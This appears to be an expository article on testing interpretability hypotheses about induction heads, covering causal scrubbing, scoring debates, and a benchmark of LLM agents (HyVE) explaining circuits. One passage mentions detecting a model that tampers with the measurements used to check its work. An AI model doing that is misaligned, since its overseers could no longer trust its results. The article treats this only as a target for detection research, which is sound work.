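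A good revision makes a prediction that the failed version didn't make. The three-token window predicts that if two earlier passages contain [A] followed by different words, the induction heads should attend more to the passage that also matches the words before [A]. Saanum (2025) found similar sensitivity to context in five induction heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger language model. This supports longer matches, but not the specific length of three.

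Parroting makes predictions too, but adding it changes what the hypothesis is about. The original hypothesis said that heads 1.5 and 1.6 affect the output by induction. If head 1.5 also parrots, that claim is false, and the fourth version is a new hypothesis about two behaviours. The researchers could have hidden this by limiting the scope to the induction subset, where the third version explained 75.9%. Instead, they kept all tokens in scope and reported the poor result on repeats.

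One revision in the causal scrubbing study comes closer to a rescue. Head 0.0 doesn't always attend to the preceding token. For example, at "ve" in "I've" it skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". The researchers listed several such exceptions, including positions after "a" or "an", and divided all positions into typical and atypical ones. This raised the score from 86% to 89%. They had drawn the exceptions from examples they had seen, and said the rule was clearly somewhat wrong. The rule can still fail, because it predicts that we can swap the head's attention patterns between any two atypical positions.

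Both studies reported their failed versions, so readers can see how many attempts came before the final score. Neither describes testing the final version on a fresh sample. The path-patching study used 100,000 documents held out from the model's training, but the researchers developed their hypotheses on the same documents. With so many documents, the score would probably be similar on a new sample from the same source. The larger risk is that parroting is the wrong explanation for why the nine extra paths help.

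### The test that is still missing

A confirmatory test should therefore cover the explanation as well as the score. Head 1.6 provides a useful control, because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues attribute parroting only to head 1.5. We can give head 1.6 the same nine paths and see whether the score rises just as much. The thresholds here are again illustrative:

> We will test the fourth version, without further changes, on 100,000 new documents from the same source. It will explain at least 70% of the effect of heads 1.5 and 1.6. Compared with the third version, the nine extra paths into head 1.5's keys will add at least 15 points on all tokens, and more on the repeats subset than on the induction subset. Adding the same paths to head 1.6 instead will increase the effect explained by less than 5 points. The complete hypothesis fails if it explains less than 60%. The parroting explanation fails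 if head 1.6 gains as much as head 1.5, or if the gain on the repeats subset is no larger than on the induction subset.

The variables need their own test. We could take a text containing [A][B] ... [A] and replace head 0.0's output at [B] with its output from a copy of the text in which [C] precedes [B]. If the output records the preceding token, the induction heads should attend less to [B] from the second [A]. If we also change the second [A] to [C], they should attend more to [B] than they would with head 0.0's original output. If neither change in attention occurs, the record must be elsewhere or contain something other than the preceding token.

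If the hypothesis passed its test, the result would apply only to this small model. Induction heads in larger models can differ in what they copy as well as how they match. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes heads that copy individual tokens from heads that seem to carry the representation of a whole word.

### Are such scores worth pursuing?

In a later review under Redwood Research's post, Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers who developed causal scrubbing, still considered the causal scrubbing metric the most reasonable one by a wide margin. But he thought the project's main contribution was negative. Induction heads had turned out not to be the simple circuit many people described, and the team's results for the IOI circuit were mediocre. The team gave up interpretability research a few months later.

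Shlegeris believes nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a realistic model, and nobody is likely to. He would judge methods that use a model's internals by how well they perform on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements people use to check its work.

One commenter on the same page agreed with much of this, including that people avoid causal scrubbing partly because their explanations keep scoring poorly on it. But the commenter had tested a published explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic and found that it held up quite well. Others had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to interpretability puzzles. Shlegeris accepted these examples. They all involve toy models, so they don't contradict his claim.

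Thomas Kwa, another commenter, asked whether the pessimism extends to unlabelled circuits, which identify the parts of a model that do a task but not what each part means. The person who replied said that Shlegeris had meant explanations that people can fully understand, and had no firm view on unlabelled circuits. Someone else liked the method but worried that it sets too strict a standard for what counts as a circuit.

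The main disagreement in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a discussion between Greenblatt, Nanda, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023), was also about how high to set the threshold. One participant argued that explanations of large models need to recover about 99% of performance. By the usual measure, GPT-2 small already achieves most of GPT-4's performance, because much of predicting text depends on simple patterns. An explanation that recovers 90% could therefore leave out everything that makes the larger model more capable or more dangerous.

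The opposing view was that an explanation can be useful without covering everything, and that the ablation may have caused some of the missing performance. The reply was that the ablation may do this damage because the explanation is wrong. Rohin Shah commented that researchers don't reach 99% with sparse explanations, even for parts of a model's behaviour.

Shlegeris is right that a score means little until we know what it will be used for. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say they haven't shown how their measure relates to any practical use. An explanation that covers 73.5% of two heads' effect may be enough to predict where a model will wrongly repeat a name, but not to rule out a rare failure.

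A useful intervention doesn't remove the need to test the hypothesis, though. It can change a model's behaviour through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, so it may work well even if the explanation behind it is false. Poor scores can also lead to discoveries, as when the search for the missing effect uncovered parroting.

Much weaker claims about induction heads can still be informative. Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated a small share of these heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern-recognition tasks fell by up to about 32%, to near chance. This is good evidence that the heads matter for such tasks, whether or not the simple story of how they work is correct.

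### Agents that test their own hypotheses

Proposing, testing and revising hypotheses takes a lot of work, and researchers have begun to hand it to language models. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built a system called HyVE that works through a known circuit one component at a time:

1. It runs code to observe the component's activations or attention.
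2. It proposes what the component does.
3. It plans and runs an intervention, then decides whether the result supports the proposal.
4. If the result refutes the proposal, it tries again, up to three times in total.

Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on 84 small transformers with 163 labelled components. Each transformer was trained to follow a known program, so the researchers could check the explanations against the right answers. They left out IOI because the agents might have remembered the published circuit.

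| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components given the right category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks identified correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code runs without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

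The category scores are less impressive than they look, because there are only five categories and 72 of the 163 components belong to the same one. Always choosing that category would score 44%. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best models did only moderately well on them. The ratings of test plans come from only 17 components.

The models had more trouble testing hypotheses than forming them. On those 17 components, the hypotheses from the three strongest models almost always followed from their observations. GPT-5.4 planned the best experiments, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote reliable code but planned weaker experiments.

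Some plans didn't test the hypothesis. In one circuit, a component calculates the length of the sequence, but the agent proposed that it transforms each token separately. The agent then planned to ablate three neurons and look for an effect, which would not have distinguished its proposal from the truth.

Testing improved the explanations. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of correctly identified tasks fell by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. But an agent can identify a task correctly without testing anything. On a subset of 31 tasks, Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent running the same Claude model. Both identified about 77% of the tasks, although Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it guessed from the examples without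 loading the network.

One weakness of HyVE is that the same agent proposes a hypothesis, designs the test and judges the result. The agent accepts the first hypothesis that passes, without testing it again on fresh data. If it runs out of attempts, it keeps the last hypothesis as a tentative explanation. Khan and colleagues say that failed and incomplete experiments should remain visible to human reviewers.

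They also tried the system on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Human raters judged 8 of Claude's 10 component descriptions correct and the other 2 partly correct. GPT-5.4 got 6 right and 3 partly right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had given the best descriptions on the small networks, got only 1 right and 7 wrong. It often mistook activations that merely correlated with the answer for causes of it. Newer models may avoid this mistake, but one circuit with ten components is too small a test to show how reliable any of these agents would be on other circuits.
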